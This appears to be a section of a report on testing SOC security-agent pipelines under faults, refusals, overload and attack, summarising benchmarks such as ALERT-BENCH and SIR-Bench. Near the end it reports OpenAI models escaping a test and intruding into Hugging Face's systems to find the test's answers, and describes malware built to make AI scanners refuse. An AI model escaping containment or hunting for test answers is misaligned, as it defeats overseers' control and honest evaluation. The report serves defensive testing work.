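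Two other measures did restore service, as long as the server did not cancel abandoned requests. A retry budget worked, although many requests from the burst still got no answer. Connecting each retry to the original request, if that request was still running, eventually got every request answered. A SOC whose pipeline fails to recover could test both measures.

Zhang and Wang's definition of recovery is also useful. It requires two consecutive one-minute periods in which the system answers at least 98 per cent of new requests on time and has almost nothing waiting. A SOC might use ten-minute periods. It should check the old alerts separately, because a system can meet this definition after abandoning some of them.

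A team can test how its pipeline handles a tool that never responds by putting a small program between the agent and its tools to withhold the replies. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can delay tool and model calls or return false rate-limit errors. The software also marks each affected step in the run's record.

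The team should check that the fault occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), faults attached to one tool occurred in only 71 to 74 per cent of trials, because agents didn't always call that tool. A SOC could easily mistake a run in which the fault never occurred for a pass.

The team should also vary how long the fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, temporary and intermittent faults. An intermittent fault may be the hardest to handle, because a circuit breaker that counts consecutive failures won't open if every third call succeeds.

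One test uses a model that always refuses. About 20 urgent alerts arrive in half an hour, and each takes an analyst 30 minutes. They need ten hours of work, but four analysts have only two hours between them in that time. The pipeline can therefore pass only if a fallback handles most of the alerts.

Simulated refusals test how the pipeline handles a refusal, but they can't show what the real model will refuse. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises teams to test commercial models on real malicious material before an incident. The SOC should repeat this test when a provider changes its model or guardrails.

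The team can test **a case that uses its whole budget** without attack text, because a script can hold a worker and use up tokens until the limit stops it. The team should first run one such case to measure any overrun. Running thirty cases an hour then raises the pipeline's utilisation to about 82 per cent.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates temporary rate limits from suspended accounts, where a retry can't succeed. A SOC should test both, because its pipeline can reasonably wait for the quota to refill after hitting a rate limit but needs to switch to another provider if the account is suspended.

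The team should run the absent-approver test outside office hours and without warning the analyst on duty. The 15-minute limit gives the pipeline time to try a second analyst and then a manager. SANS suggests that teams ask whether anyone would be paged within an hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. In July 2026, the intruder at Hugging Face moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting to page someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day.

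### What evaluations of SOC agents measure

Published evaluations mostly test whether agents reach the right verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detailed one, ALERT-BENCH, in October. It replays four days of recorded logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. An agent receives one alert, searches the logs for evidence, and dismisses or escalates the alert. The test has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

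The researchers compared five common agent designs, all using the older model GPT-4.1. One agent made up to three searches and then decided. Another chose each search after seeing the previous result. A third ran three separate investigations and took a majority vote. The last two reviewed their own conclusions. All five missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. The simplest design did best and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert compared with up to 33,000 for the others.

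Many mistakes followed searches that found nothing. The agent that searched step by step dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. If an overloaded log server returns an empty result instead of an error, an agent may quickly and confidently close the alert for a real attack. A SOC should therefore add a test in which the log search wrongly returns nothing, and the pipeline passes only if it leaves the alert undecided.

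Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and took an average of 12.7 seconds per alert.

AIDA escalated a high share of alerts, 18.4 per cent, because 18 per cent of the alerts were attacks. It escalated only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At that rate, 400 harmless alerts an hour would produce about five escalations, which the four analysts in the earlier example could handle. A real SOC would probably see more harmless alerts escalated, because three detection rules produced 96 per cent of the harmless alerts in the test. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from two kinds of web scanning.

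Every investigation in ALERT-BENCH ends in a dismissal or an escalation, so the benchmark does not count unfinished runs. AIDA has to propose a verdict once it has used its five searches for a round, and an investigation that ran out of searches appears in the results only as a right or wrong answer. The researchers recorded tokens, tool calls and time for each alert, but they published averages and did not test the agents under load.

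Other evaluations have similar gaps:

- Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 cases based on real incidents. It detected 97.1 per cent of attacks but rejected only 73.4 per cent of false alarms. At that rate, 400 harmless alerts an hour would send 106 to analysts, although the researchers designed the false alarms to look suspicious. The three measures are accuracy, new evidence found and suitable use of tools.
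- *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on security investigations. Its seven research questions cover why models fail and how consistent they are, but not how they perform under load.
- *APTInvestBench* (2026) varies which logs are available and checks whether agents cite evidence for each of the attacker's actions. This is useful for testing what happens when a log source fails.

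Eilertsen and colleagues counted unresolved investigations by allowing "uncertain" as a verdict. GPT-5-mini identified the attack in all 100 runs on malicious logs, but it answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on harmless logs and asked for a second pass in 98 of those. A SOC that tested this model only on attacks would give it a perfect score, then find that it used extra worker time on ordinary alerts and sent them all to analysts.

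*CT0* (2026) tested part of a SOC under overload. A security model had to choose which quarter of 1.59 million alerts, sorted into groups, analysts should review. It kept only 6.0 per cent of the groups linked to attacks, while a simple ranking by alert counts kept 42.4 per cent and a random choice would have kept about a quarter. A SOC should therefore compare its own ranking with a random choice and a ranking by alert counts before relying on it in a flood of alerts.

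Canale overloaded the detectors that produce alerts, but not the language model that investigates them. When Canale tripled the event rate from a level the detectors could handle, queueing every event preserved detection, but the slowest 1 per cent of detections took at least 4.7 hours. At ten times the manageable rate, dropping the excess removed 72 per cent of events and reduced the share of attacks detected from 70 to 43 per cent. No published evaluation appears to have tested a complete SOC agent pipeline this way.

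### Public reports of real lock-ups

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe an attacker locking up a working SOC agent pipeline. The closest known case was at Hugging Face, where commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands. The company's own AI triage kept working and helped to detect the intrusion. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, the intruder was a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test and were looking for its answers. The refusals were a side effect, not the result of an attempt to stall the investigators.

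The Hades malware is better evidence of intent, because it was apparently written to make AI scanners refuse to scan it. But the published accounts don't name a SOC whose pipeline it stopped. Criminals also regularly flood inboxes, although the known cases targeted employees rather than AI pipelines.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Companies seldom publish details of failures in their security teams, and they might not investigate a delay if the agent still reaches the right answer. A SOC can make an attack easier to recognise by recording what the agent was reading when each case stalled, then checking whether several stalled cases involve the same sender, file or tool.
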